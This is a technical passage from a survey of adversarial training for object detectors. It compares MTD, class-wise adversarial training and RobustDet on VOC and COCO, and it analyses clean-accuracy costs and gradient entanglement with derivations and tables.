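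On COCO, MTD lowered SSD's clean AP50 from 39.8 to 27.8 and raised its score under RAP from 2.8 to 16.5. However, RAP is the only attack for which Zhang and Wang report COCO results, and it was the one robust detectors withstood best on VOC. They also used MTD to train five other combinations of detector and backbone on COCO, with quite different balances between clean accuracy and robustness. These five scored between 18.0 and 24.7 on clean images and lost at most 3.1 points under RAP, while the SSD with VGG-16 lost 11.3. The paper gives no results for the five after normal training, so MTD's effect on their clean accuracy is unknown.

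The robust detector still struggled with small objects, which are also difficult for standard detectors, and Zhang and Wang thought better architectures might be necessary. It also gave low confidence to objects from classes that look alike, and in other images it got the box or the label wrong. The low confidence would make sense if adversarial training removes fragile details that help separate similar classes, but the paper shows only example images and does not measure how much each kind of failure contributes to the loss of clean accuracy.

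Part of the loss in clean accuracy may come from batch normalization, which the SSDs of 2019 used. Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network using statistics from the current batch of images. *LipSSD* (2026) describes a new implementation of MTD that scored 46.6 on clean VOC images with batch normalization. A version without batch normalization did better on both clean and attacked images. That experiment limited the overall size of the attack's change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, so it is only indirect evidence about the original detector.

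### Balancing the classes in the attack

Two years later, *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) identified a different weakness in the training attack, a class imbalance that the class-wise attack corrects. SSD's loss averages over all default boxes that match an object. If a crowd matches 40 boxes and a dog matches 4, the dog contributes about 9 per cent of the terms, so the detector gets little training in finding a dog under attack.

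A single object can also dominate. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an attack can keep raising the loss of an object that the detector already misclassifies while it leaves others nearly untouched. Chen and colleagues dealt with both problems by attacking a different loss:

$$L_{\text{cw}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{j=1}^{n_c} \Big[ \min\big(\ell_{\text{cls},j}, \beta\big) + \min\big(\ell_{\text{loc},j}, \beta\big) \Big].$$

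Here $C$ is the number of classes in the image, $n_c$ is the number of matched default boxes of class $c$, and the inner sum runs over those boxes. In the example, the crowd and the dog now each have half the weight, so a box on the dog counts ten times as much as a box on a person. The cap $\beta$ was 6 in their main experiments. For cross-entropy, a loss of 6 means the detector gives the correct class a probability of about 0.25 per cent. Raising a box's loss past the cap doesn't help the attack, so it targets the other boxes.

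In the published algorithm for class-wise adversarial training (CWAT), the class weights and caps shape only the attack, while the ordinary loss is still used to update the detector's weights. A simpler variant, object-wise training, keeps the cap on each object but leaves out the class weights.

CWAT also reverses MTD's main design choice by raising the two losses together. Chen and colleagues objected that MTD considers them independently, so the image it keeps may not attack both of the detector's outputs effectively. They compared the methods on SSD with a budget of 8 and ten PGD steps, using their own implementation of MTD because Zhang and Wang's code was not available. The MTD version in the table uses a faster form of adversarial training that reuses gradients. All figures are AP50.

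| Dataset and training | Clean images | Classification attack | Localization attack | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, standard | 75.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| VOC, MTD (fast) | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 18.2 |
| VOC, object-wise | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 | 20.3 |
| VOC, CWAT | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 19.9 |
| COCO, standard | 45.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| COCO, MTD (fast) | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
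| COCO, object-wise | 21.1 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 7.4 |
| COCO, CWAT | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 9.2 |

On VOC, the class weights did not help, and object-wise training scored about half a point higher than CWAT in every column of the results. On COCO, CWAT beat object-wise training by 1.5 to 4.2 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the VOC images, most of which contain only a few classes and so leave little to balance. CWAT also scored one or two points higher than MTD under attack on COCO, but half a point lower on clean images.

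CWAT balances the attack across classes during training, but the resulting robustness was still uneven. Under the class-wise attack on VOC, its average precision was 43.5 for cars and 3.3 for cows. With object-wise training, the figures were 42.5 and 5.8, so the class weights slightly widened the gap between these two classes.

These results also allow a rough test of whether scarce data causes the loss of clean accuracy, because the budget was the same on both datasets. CWAT lost 23.9 points of clean accuracy on VOC and 21.4 on the much larger COCO, which weakly supports the data-shortage explanation. As a share of the standard score, however, the loss was 32 per cent on VOC and 47 per cent on COCO, which is evidence against it. Neither comparison isolates the effect of dataset size, since COCO also has four times as many classes and more crowded scenes.

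The form of adversarial training also mattered. The usual ten-step version of MTD scored 19.0 on clean COCO images, 5.2 points below the fast version, and was also worse under the classification attack. According to *Supplemental Materials for Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021), each training iteration of ten-step MTD needs 23 backward passes through the network, compared with 2 for the fast form of CWAT, which trained 3.19 times as fast in practice.

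The cap on the loss had a still larger effect on clean accuracy. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues capped the total class loss and the total box loss instead of the losses of individual objects. They found these AP50 figures on VOC:

| Cap on each loss | Clean images | Classification attack | Localization attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.5 | 19.1 | 29.7 |
| 4 | 47.7 | 19.0 | 32.7 |
| 6 | 43.0 | 21.8 | 33.4 |
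| 8 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 33.1 |
| No cap | 46.9 | 17.3 | 31.0 |

Raising the cap from 2 to 8 lowered clean AP50 by 19.2 points, while the scores under the two attacks rose by 1.3 and 3.4. With a low cap, the attack gains nothing by raising a loss that is already moderately high, so the cap may keep the detector from training on images that lower its clean accuracy and that it learns little from. The result without a cap does not fit this pattern, since the clean score was well above the one with a cap of 8. Either the relation between the cap and clean accuracy is more complicated, or individual training runs vary a good deal.

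### Later comparisons with the summed loss

An attack without a cap is an attack on the summed loss, so the last row of that table can be compared with MTD. Clean AP50 was almost the same, at 46.9 for the summed loss and 46.6 for the fast version of MTD, but MTD was 4.8 points better under the classification attack and 4.1 points better under the localization attack. Zhang and Wang had found a 9.3-point advantage for MTD on clean images. That advantage disappeared in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, which started from pre-trained detectors.

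Xu, Huang and Pan (2020), in *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness*, proposed that the large drop in clean accuracy seen in 2019 came from training with a large perturbation budget and a single attack step. They suspected catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the one-step attack used in training but not stronger attacks. That explanation is uncertain, because the scores of the detectors that Zhang and Wang trained on single losses stayed fairly stable as the number of PGD steps increased. It still suggests a way to lose less clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues reduced the budget for one-step training to about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale and weighted the clean and adversarial losses equally.

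With these changes, the one-stage detector YOLOv3 scored 49.0 on clean COCO images after training on the summed loss and 48.8 with MTD's rule. Standard training gave 54.5, so the drop in clean accuracy shrank to less than 6 points with either method. Robustness also improved very little. Under attacks with a budget of about 7.7, AP50 rose from 6.5 with standard training to 8.9 with the summed loss and 8.8 with MTD's rule. On VOC, Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on YOLOv3 and a version of Faster R-CNN, using one, two or three attack steps in training. MTD's rule scored 0.5 to 3.6 points higher than the summed loss under attack, and its clean score ranged from 2.3 points lower to 0.4 higher.

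Fujii, Kera and Kawamoto (2021), in *Adversarially Trained Object Detector for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, also found that the choice of loss mattered little. Their purpose was different, as they trained YOLOv3 on photographs and tested it on artworks. YOLOv3 has a third loss, for whether a box contains any object, so their version of MTD makes three images, one for each loss, and keeps the one with the highest total loss. A single step on the summed loss worked about as well.

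Fujii and colleagues found that adversarial training raised mean average precision on artworks by up to 7.7 per cent over standard training, but lowered accuracy when the test images differed only slightly from the training photographs, for example in the weather. They attribute this to the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues. They argue that such features help on images much like the training photographs but fail on paintings and drawings, where a detector that relies on sturdier features does better. The results fit that explanation, though the experiments did not isolate the features.

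### Why later papers quote a higher cost for MTD

Reports of MTD's drop in clean accuracy on VOC differ, although its clean score is 48.0 in each case. Against Zhang and Wang's own baseline of 72.1, the drop is 24.1 points, which Xu and colleagues rounded to about 25. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022), which introduced RobustDet, gives a drop of 29.5 points because it compares MTD with a stronger standard SSD that scored 77.5.

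Zhang and Wang trained their standard detector from scratch with batch normalization. Dong and colleagues left out batch normalization and began adversarial training from a detector that already worked on clean images. The extra 5.4 points in their figure are the gap between two normally trained SSDs, so adversarial training did not cause them. The correct drop in clean accuracy for MTD is therefore 24.1 points.

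The choice of baseline also changes how MTD compares with CWAT. Dong and colleagues report that CWAT loses 26.2 points, again measured from 77.5, which is 3.3 fewer than MTD. Measured from each method's own baseline, MTD loses 24.1 points and CWAT 23.9, which is practically the same. A stronger baseline is still useful to a developer who wants to know how far a robust detector falls short of the best available SSD, but it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost to the training method itself.

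### What researchers believed by 2021

Most of the evidence up to 2021 suggested that better-chosen attack images could give a detector some robustness at a budget of 8, with a loss of roughly 20 to 30 points of clean AP50. Researchers disagreed about which attack images to use, and the measured differences were often small. When Li and colleagues later retested MTD and CWAT with a finer-stepped attack, neither improved much on plain adversarial training. Smaller budgets and mixed batches reduced the loss of clean accuracy but left little robustness. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Self-Knowledge Distillation* (2021) names one exception, Det-AdvProp, a method from *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) that improved both clean accuracy and robustness over standard training.

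## Measuring the conflict between clean and adversarial images, 2022

MTD and CWAT both changed the attack images but not the detector's architecture. Dong and colleagues looked for the cause of the lost clean accuracy in the detector's weights, which have to serve both clean and adversarial images. They use the term "detection robustness bottleneck" for a large loss of accuracy on clean images that brings only limited robustness. They argue that clean and adversarial images change the shared weights in conflicting ways, so that learning from one kind undoes some of what the detector learned from the other. They supported this with two measurements, one of losses and one of gradients.

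They also present the bottleneck as specific to detectors, arguing that robust classifiers usually lose little clean accuracy, but the contrast is weaker than they suggest. The CIFAR-10 network of Tsipras and colleagues lost 12.6 points at a budget of 8, about half the 24.1 points that MTD lost, although accuracy and AP50 are not on the same scale.

### The loss-change test

The first measurement takes a detector that has finished adversarial training, trains it a little more on one batch of images, and checks what happens to its loss on a different batch. In the algorithm that Dong and colleagues give in their supplement, the steps are:

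1. Record the detector's loss on batch B.
2. Attack the images in batch A, if the test calls for adversarial training images.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on batch A.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the detector has made $m$ updates.
5. Record the loss on batch B again and subtract the first value.

A negative result means training on batch A helped with batch B, and a positive one means it hurt. Either batch can be clean or adversarial. The attacks raise both the class loss and the box loss. The results come from 3,000 trials, each with two randomly chosen batches.

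Dong and colleagues tried 3, 5 and 7 updates on MTD and chose 5. The loss changes grew with the number of updates, $m$, but that pattern alone gives no reason to prefer 5 to 7. The growth is expected because the updates use momentum, which adds a share of the previous update to each new one. With a constant gradient and a momentum of 0.9, the value they used for training, 3, 5 and 7 updates would move the weights as far as 5.6, 13.1 and 23.0 steps without momentum. The test therefore measures the combined effect of several updates, which can differ from the effect of one small step.

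For MTD, they describe three of the four possible pairings:

- Training on clean images lowered the loss on other clean images in most cases.
- Training on clean images raised the loss on most adversarial images.
- Training on adversarial images raised the loss on most clean images, and by more than clean training raised the loss on adversarial ones.

The first result shows that what the detector learned from the updates carried over to new images, so the harm to adversarial images is not just a side effect of memorising one batch. It also shows that MTD could still improve on clean images, as expected of a detector that has lost more than 20 points on them.

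The second result would be likely even if clean and adversarial images conflicted little. In Zhang and Wang's published algorithm, MTD never trains on a clean image, so near the end of training its weights should lie close to a low point of the adversarial loss. Almost any sizeable change to the weights, including one from clean updates, would then raise that loss. However, the test may understate the harm, because it keeps the adversarial images in batch B fixed. A new attack on the updated detector would usually produce a higher loss than those images do.

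The harm that adversarial training does to clean images is better evidence of a conflict, because the detector had already trained on clean images for a long time. Interpreting it requires the missing fourth pairing, the effect of adversarial updates on other adversarial images. If five more adversarial updates lowered the loss on those images, the rise in clean loss would reflect a trade-off with robustness. If they raised the loss on both kinds of image, the updates may simply have been too large for a detector that had almost finished training.

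Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) probably tested their own reproduction of MTD. They explain on their code page that MTD came without source code and that they reproduced it. The class-by-class scores in their supplement also differ slightly from Zhang and Wang's results, averaging 48.4 on clean images and 31.0 under the classification attack, compared with 48.0 and 29.1 in Zhang and Wang's paper. The scores are close enough that using a reproduction should not matter much, unless they also trained it on clean images, which would make the second result harder to explain away.

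### Gradient entanglement

The second measurement compares gradients directly. For the detector's weights, let $g_1$ be the gradient of the loss on one kind of image and $g_2$ the gradient on the other. Dong and colleagues define their gradient entanglement as

$$R = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{|g_2|^2}.$$

They give the formula without deriving it, but it has a simple meaning. Suppose the detector takes a small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the second loss, so its weights change by $-\eta g_2$. To first order, meaning that the step is small enough to treat both losses as straight lines, the losses change by

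$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2, \qquad \Delta L_2 \approx -\eta\, |g_2|^2.$$

Dividing the first by the second cancels the step size and leaves $R$. The entanglement is therefore the change in loss 1 for each unit of change in loss 2 when the detector trains on images of the second kind. Both losses fall equally if $R = 1$, loss 1 does not change if $R = 0$, and loss 1 rises as loss 2 falls if $R$ is negative.

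Suppose a model has only two weights, with a clean gradient of $(3, 1)$ and an adversarial gradient of $(-1, 2)$. The inner product of the gradients is $-3 + 2 = -1$, and the squared length of the adversarial gradient is $1 + 4 = 5$. A gradient descent step on the adversarial loss with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers that loss by 0.5 and raises the clean loss by 0.1, so $R = -0.2$. The table also shows a step on the clean loss with the same learning rate, where the squared length of the clean gradient is 10.

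| Training step | Change in clean loss | Change in adversarial loss | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial images | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| On clean images | −1.0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The harm is 0.1 in both rows because each cross-effect is the step size times the same inner product. For small steps, then, adversarial training cannot on average harm clean images more than clean training harms adversarial ones. Dong and colleagues did find such a difference in the loss-change test, so it must come from the size of the updates. One likely reason is that adversarial images usually have higher loss and larger gradients, so their updates move the weights further, to where the straight-line approximation fails.

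The example also shows that $R$ can be negative when the two gradients only weakly oppose each other. Here they are 98 degrees apart, slightly more than a right angle. $R$ also depends on their lengths, so doubling the clean gradient to $(6, 2)$ doubles $R$ to −0.4 without changing the angle. A difference in $R$ between two layers or two detectors may therefore come from the angle, the relative lengths or both.

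### Results layer by layer

Dong and colleagues computed $R$ separately for the convolutional layers of an adversarially trained SSD, with the clean gradient as $g_1$ and the adversarial gradient as $g_2$. They describe the values as quite high, with some negative values in the first few layers, and interpret both findings as signs of conflict. They take the high values to mean that the detector does not properly distinguish the features of clean and adversarial images, and the negative values to mean that some clean and adversarial images push the weights in completely opposite directions.

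Only negative values of $R$ fit the derivation above. A high positive $R$ means that training on adversarial images also lowers the clean loss, at least for a small step. This is interference only in the loose sense that training on one kind of image affects the other.

This leaves a puzzle, because positive values in most layers suggest that the two kinds of image help each other, while the loss-change test found that they hurt. Both can be true. The value for the whole network is a weighted average of the values for its layers, and each layer's weight is its share of the squared length of the adversarial gradient. Suppose the first layers have $R = -0.5$ and a 70 per cent share, while the later ones have $R = 0.4$ and a 30 per cent share. The whole network then has

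$$R = 0.7 \times (-0.5) + 0.3 \times 0.4 = -0.23,$$

so training on adversarial images raises the clean loss even though most layers have positive values. Dong and colleagues don't give the shares, so this remains a guess. The other possibility is again that five updates with momentum go beyond what a first-order measure can predict.

Negative values in the first layers are plausible because those layers respond to edges and fine texture, which small pixel changes disturb directly. An update that makes an early filter less sensitive to fine texture would protect it from attack but also discard detail that helps on clean images. The layer-by-layer values are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

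### The class task and the box task

Dong and colleagues also concluded that the conflict is worse for classification than for localization. In their tests, the classification attack raised the class loss much more than the localization attack raised the box loss. In their example images, the robust detector's boxes stayed roughly in place while its labels and confidence got worse. Poor class scores also harm localization indirectly, through non-maximum suppression.

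The changes in class loss and box loss are not really comparable because the losses measure different quantities, so a larger rise in one does not show more damage. AP50 puts the attacks on a common scale and mostly supports the same ranking. In tests by Li and colleagues, for example, the adversarially trained SSD scored much higher under the localization attack than under the classification attack. Part of that gap comes from the metric, because AP50 can count a detection as correct despite moderate errors in position.

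The clean scores for individual classes show the same pattern. The table compares the standard SSD with MTD for the classes whose scores fell the most and the least.

| Class | Standard SSD, clean | MTD, clean | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 83.0 | 37.9 | 45.1 |
| Sheep | 75.5 | 32.5 | 43.0 |
| Boat | 69.4 | 28.7 | 40.7 |
| Cat | 87.5 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Bird | 75.3 | 36.7 | 38.6 |
| Horse | 86.1 | 66.8 | 19.3 |
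| Bicycle | 85.7 | 66.7 | 19.0 |
| Car | 85.4 | 71.2 | 14.2 |

Dogs have the next largest drop after birds, at 35.1, so animals account for five of the six largest losses. Cows and sheep look alike, so their large drops are consistent with the low confidence that Zhang and Wang had noticed for similar classes. However, horses do not fit this pattern, and boats do not obviously resemble any other class among the 20.

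A rise in loss under attack measures vulnerability, while the clean–adversarial conflict is about how training on one kind of image affects performance on the other. Classification could therefore be the more vulnerable task without having the stronger conflict. A direct test would compute $R$ separately from the gradients of the class loss and the box loss, but Dong and colleagues did not report one.

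Their evidence from confidence scores has a similar weakness. Among boxes that MTD reported with a confidence above 0.3, the typical confidence was about 0.7 on clean images and 0.6 under attack, which they took as another sign of conflict. But training on attacked images, where even a detector's best guess is often wrong, would also lower its confidence.

### Do good robust detectors have orthogonal gradients?

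Dong and colleagues base their case for a new architecture on the claim that a highly robust detector should have one set of parameters for the features that clean and adversarial images share, and a separate set for the features specific to each. After adversarial training, such a detector would already have learned the shared features well, and only the separate sets would still need to improve. The remaining gradients should then be nearly orthogonal, with $R$ close to zero.

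Near-zero entanglement means that a small update on one kind of image hardly affects the other, but it does not measure how well the detector handles either kind. Suppose a model has four weights and uses the first two for clean images and the last two for adversarial images. Its gradients might be $(3, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, -1, 2)$. Their inner product is zero whatever the values of the weights, so $R = 0$ even if the last two weights are random and the model fails on every adversarial image.

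Unrelated gradients also tend to be nearly orthogonal by chance. In a layer with a million weights, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.001. If a detector's training has stalled and its gradients are mostly noise, its $R$ could be low for that reason alone.

Good robustness doesn't require a low $R$ either. If a detector computed the same features from a clean image and its adversarial version, both would produce the same gradient and $R$ would be 1. Dong and colleagues would read this as heavy entanglement, but the attack would have had no effect, and every update that helped on the clean image would help equally on the adversarial one. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) accordingly steers the gradients of classifiers towards a cosine of 0.8 or 0.9, whereas orthogonal gradients would have a cosine of 0.

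Separating the weights may also fail to remove the trade-off behind a conflict. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature averages $0.9y$ on clean inputs, and each of the 100 weak features averages $0.3y$. The attack lowers these averages to $0.3y$ and $-0.3y$. For a linear classifier that starts with all its weights at zero and trains with cross-entropy, the entanglement is

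$$R = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3 - 100 \times 0.3 \times 0.3}{0.3^2 + 100 \times 0.3^2} = \frac{-8.73}{9.09} \approx -0.96.$$

Almost all the progress on attacked inputs comes from changes that worsen results on clean ones. Giving the two kinds of input separate weights would bring $R$ to zero but would not help against the attacker, because the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues also covers a classifier that first guesses whether an input is adversarial. In their problem, the conflict arises from features that the attacker can reverse. Separate weights could help more with photographs, where clean and attacked images may be easier to tell apart, but measuring the conflict cannot establish that they are.

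$R$ also applies only to the adversarial images used to compute it, so a low value does not guarantee a low value under a different or stronger attack. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which studies classifiers, uses the same kind of ratio to describe updates but argues that the lengths and angles of gradients do not show how an update affects robustness. It takes trial steps and measures that effect directly, which is more like the loss-change test.

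### Conflict as a cause of the clean cost

The measurements show that MTD has both a gradient conflict and a large drop in clean accuracy, but not that the conflict causes the drop. Dong and colleagues mainly compare MTD with RobustDet, in which they measured little of either. But RobustDet also has a different architecture and training loss, and these differences could account for its higher clean AP50.

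Training one architecture in several ways would give stronger evidence. If the conflict causes the loss of clean accuracy, detectors with a more negative $R$ should lose more clean AP50, and both the conflict and the loss should grow with the budget. Reducing the conflict without changing the architecture or the attack would be a still better test.

All the conflict measurements also come from SSD-based models. The supplement reports AP50 scores for versions of Faster R-CNN and YOLOX, a more recent one-stage detector, but doesn't include the loss-change test or $R$ for either. In Faster R-CNN, both stages send gradients into the same backbone, so the conflict could be larger or smaller than in SSD, or occur in different layers.

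## RobustDet: different kernels for clean and adversarial images

To reduce the conflict between clean and adversarial images, Dong and colleagues built RobustDet, an SSD whose convolution kernels depend on the image. A kernel is the small grid of weights that a convolutional layer slides over its input, and an ordinary detector uses the same kernels for every image. In RobustDet, a small extra network first estimates how an image is perturbed, and its output determines the kernels that SSD uses to find objects.

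### From the image to the boxes

The image goes first to this extra network, the discriminator $D$. For an image $x$ it outputs $M$ weights $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_M$, none of them negative, which add up to 1. Each adversarially-aware convolution, as Dong and colleagues call their layers, stores $M$ kernels $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ of the same size and combines them into one:

$$\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i(x)\, \theta_i.$$

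The layer then convolves its input with $\theta(x)$ in the usual way.

Suppose a layer has two kernels, with the values 2 and −1 at the same position. If the discriminator gives a clean image the weights (0.95, 0.05), the combined kernel has the value 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 1 = 1.85 at that position. If an adversarial image gets the weights (0.05, 0.95), the value is −0.85, so the layer's response to the same pattern has the opposite sign. If an image gets the weights (0.5, 0.5), the value is 0.5.

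Chen, Dai and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea of combining kernels in *Dynamic Convolution* to make small, fast networks more accurate. They did not study attacks. In their design, each layer uses its own input to compute the weights for combining its kernels. RobustDet instead computes these weights from the whole image before detection starts, and training pushes the discriminator to give clean and adversarial images different weights.

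The rest of the network is SSD with a VGG-16 backbone. It leaves out batch normalization, which earlier work found makes networks easier to attack. One version of RobustDet also has a reconstruction module inside the backbone, after the layer that supplies SSD's first feature map. The detector predicts boxes and classes as a standard SSD does.

### Training the discriminator

Separate kernels are useful only if the discriminator gives the two kinds of image different weights. Dong and colleagues trained it with a triplet loss, a method they took from face recognition. Each triplet has an anchor image $x^a$, an image $x^p$ of the same kind (both clean or both adversarial) and an image $x^n$ of the other kind. For $N_T$ triplets from a batch, the loss is

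$$L_{\text{aid}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N_T} \Big[ \text{JS}\big(D(x_i^a), D(x_i^p)\big) - \text{JS}\big(D(x_i^a), D(x_i^n)\big) + \gamma \Big]_+ .$$

The brackets replace negative values with zero, and the margin $\gamma$ is 0.6. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It compares each distribution with their average:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 \text{KL}\Big(P, \tfrac{P+Q}{2}\Big) + \tfrac12 \text{KL}\Big(Q, \tfrac{P+Q}{2}\Big), \qquad \text{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

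JS is 0 when two distributions are identical and largest when no kernel has weight in both. A triplet adds nothing to the loss once the anchor is at least 0.6 further from the image of the other kind than from the image of its own kind.

That margin is hard to meet, because JS cannot exceed 0.693 with natural logarithms or 1 with base-2 logarithms. Dong and colleagues do not specify the base. Suppose there are two kernels, with weights $(1-p, p)$ for every clean image and $(p, 1-p)$ for every adversarial image. The loss then reaches zero at weights of about 0.98 and 0.02 with natural logarithms, or 0.92 and 0.08 with base 2. With either base, training pushes the discriminator towards selecting one kernel for clean images and the other for adversarial images.

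This allows little use of a shared kernel, although Dong and colleagues argued that a robust detector needs parameters for shared features. If three kernels have weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0) for clean images and (0.5, 0, 0.5) for adversarial ones, JS is half its maximum. That is below the margin with either logarithm base, so the loss pushes weight away from the shared kernel. The shared kernel could keep at most 13 per cent of the weight with natural logarithms, or 40 per cent with base 2. The separate kernels could still each learn the shared features, but this duplication would use some capacity.

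### Reconstructing the clean image

The optional module, Consistent Features with Reconstruction (CFR), is meant to make the features of an adversarial image resemble those of its clean original. It borrows from the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into random features and then rebuilds the image from them. During training it works as follows:

1. The first part of the backbone computes features from a clean or adversarial image.
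2. Two further layers use them to predict a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each of $N$ new features.
3. The module draws each new feature at random from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Together these form the vector $z$.
4. A generator $G$ turns $z$ into an image, and the loss compares the result with the clean image.
5. The rest of SSD detects objects from the same $z$.

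The reconstruction loss is

$$L_{\text{re}} = |G(z) - x|^2,$$

where $x$ is the clean image even if the input was adversarial. Both versions of a photograph must therefore lead to the same reconstruction, which should bring their features closer together. At test time the detector uses the means directly, without random noise, and does not need the generator.

A second loss controls the predicted distributions:

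$$L_{\text{kld}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{2N}\big(-\log \sigma_j^2 + \mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1\big).$$

The term is smallest when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, so it keeps the standard deviations from vanishing but pulls the means towards zero. Dong and colleagues explain that it stops both from collapsing towards zero, which is right only for the standard deviations. The reconstruction and detection losses have to keep the means informative.

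The total loss is

$$L = \beta\,(L_{\text{det}} + a L_{\text{aid}}) + b L_{\text{re}} + c L_{\text{kld}},$$

with $\beta = 0.75$, $a = 3$, $b = 0.16$ and $c = 5$. Multiplied out, this is $0.75 L_{\text{det}} + 2.25 L_{\text{aid}} + 0.16 L_{\text{re}} + 5 L_{\text{kld}}$. The coefficients do not show how much each term matters, because the terms have different scales. The version without CFR has no use for the last two.

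Dong and colleagues select MTD's type of adversarial image for training on their code page. Their paper specifies 20 PGD steps with a budget of 8.

### Why different weights separate the gradients

This design reduces gradient entanglement by scaling each kernel's gradient by its weight. Let $G$ now be the gradient of the detection loss with respect to the combined kernel $\theta(x)$. Kernel $\theta_i$ is multiplied by $\pi_i$ in the combination, so by the chain rule its gradient is $\pi_i G$. A kernel with a small weight for an image therefore has little effect on the output and is updated very little by that image.

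Write $\pi^c$ and $G_c$ for the weights and gradient of a clean image, and $\pi^a$ and $G_a$ for those of an adversarial one. Placing the gradients of all $M$ kernels in one long vector gives

$$g_c = (\pi^c_1 G_c, \dots, \pi^c_M G_c), \qquad g_a = (\pi^a_1 G_a, \dots, \pi^a_M G_a).$$

Their inner product is

$$g_c \cdot g_a = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi^c_i \pi^a_i\,(G_c \cdot G_a) = (\pi^c \cdot \pi^a)(G_c \cdot G_a).$$

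The length of $g_c$ is $|\pi^c|\,|G_c|$, and likewise for $g_a$. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives

$$\cos(g_c, g_a) = \cos(\pi^c, \pi^a)\,\cos(G_c, G_a).$$

If clean and adversarial images get the weights (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95), the inner product of the weight vectors is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. Each vector has a squared length of 0.905, so the cosine between them is 0.095 / 0.905, or about 0.105. The cosine between the clean and adversarial gradients is multiplied by this factor. If both kinds of image get the same weights, the factor is 1 and the extra kernels don't help.

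The earlier two-weight example, with a clean gradient of $(3, 1)$ and an adversarial gradient of $(-1, 2)$, shows the effect on the losses. The table gives the result of one step on the adversarial image with a learning rate of 0.1. The last column is the entanglement $R$, the change in clean loss per unit change in adversarial loss.

| Kernels and weights | Change in adversarial loss | Change in clean loss | R |
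|---|---|---|---|
| One shared kernel | −0.500 | +0.1000 | −0.20 |
| Two kernels, equal weights for both images | −0.250 | +0.0500 | −0.20 |
| Two kernels, (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) | −0.453 | +0.0095 | −0.02 |

Equal weights halve both the progress on the adversarial image and the harm to the clean one, just as a smaller learning rate would. Separate weights keep 90% of that progress while removing 90% of the harm.

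The weights are never negative, so the factor cannot be negative either. RobustDet can therefore weaken a conflict between clean and adversarial gradients but cannot reverse it. It weakens helpful effects by the same proportion, so in layers where adversarial updates would also have improved results on clean images, most of that benefit disappears.

The derivation ignores gradients through the discriminator. Clean and adversarial images share the discriminator's parameters, which affect the detection loss by setting the weights, so their gradients could still conflict there. The $G_c$ and $G_a$ in the factor are also gradients within RobustDet and come from different combined kernels, so their cosine may differ from the one in an ordinary SSD.

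Uneven weights can also slow learning. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Dynamic Convolution via Matrix Decomposition*, point out that a small weight can suppress the learning of its kernel, especially early in training. Chen and colleagues had the same problem in their dynamic-convolution experiments, where a small classifier with dynamic kernels reached only 64.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 65.4 per cent for its ordinary counterpart. Making the weights nearly equal raised the dynamic classifier's accuracy to 69.4 per cent.

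Gradient separation, by contrast, needs weights that are as unequal as possible. With two kernels this may do little harm, because clean images train one and adversarial images train the other. With more kernels, some could receive small weights from both kinds of image and learn very little. Dong and colleagues do not say how many kernels they used.

### The scores reported in 2022

Dong and colleagues tested RobustDet at a perturbation budget of 8, using 20-step PGD for the classification and localization attacks and 150 steps for DAG, which pushes objects towards chosen wrong labels. In a 2023 study of backbones, Li and colleagues attacked the released model with smaller PGD steps and found that it had no robustness left. The AP50 figures below are Dong and colleagues' claims from 2022, before that test.

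| Dataset and detector | Clean images | Classification attack | Localization attack | Class-wise attack | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, standard SSD | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| VOC, MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 18.2 | 28.5 |
| VOC, CWAT | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 19.9 | 50.3 |
| VOC, RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 52.0 |
| VOC, RobustDet with CFR | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 56.6 |
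| COCO, standard SSD | 42.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| COCO, MTD | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 | 7.7 | – |
| COCO, CWAT | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 9.2 | – |
| COCO, RobustDet | 36.7 | 20.6 | 19.4 | 20.5 | 24.5 |
| COCO, RobustDet with CFR | 36.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 19.9 | 16.5 |

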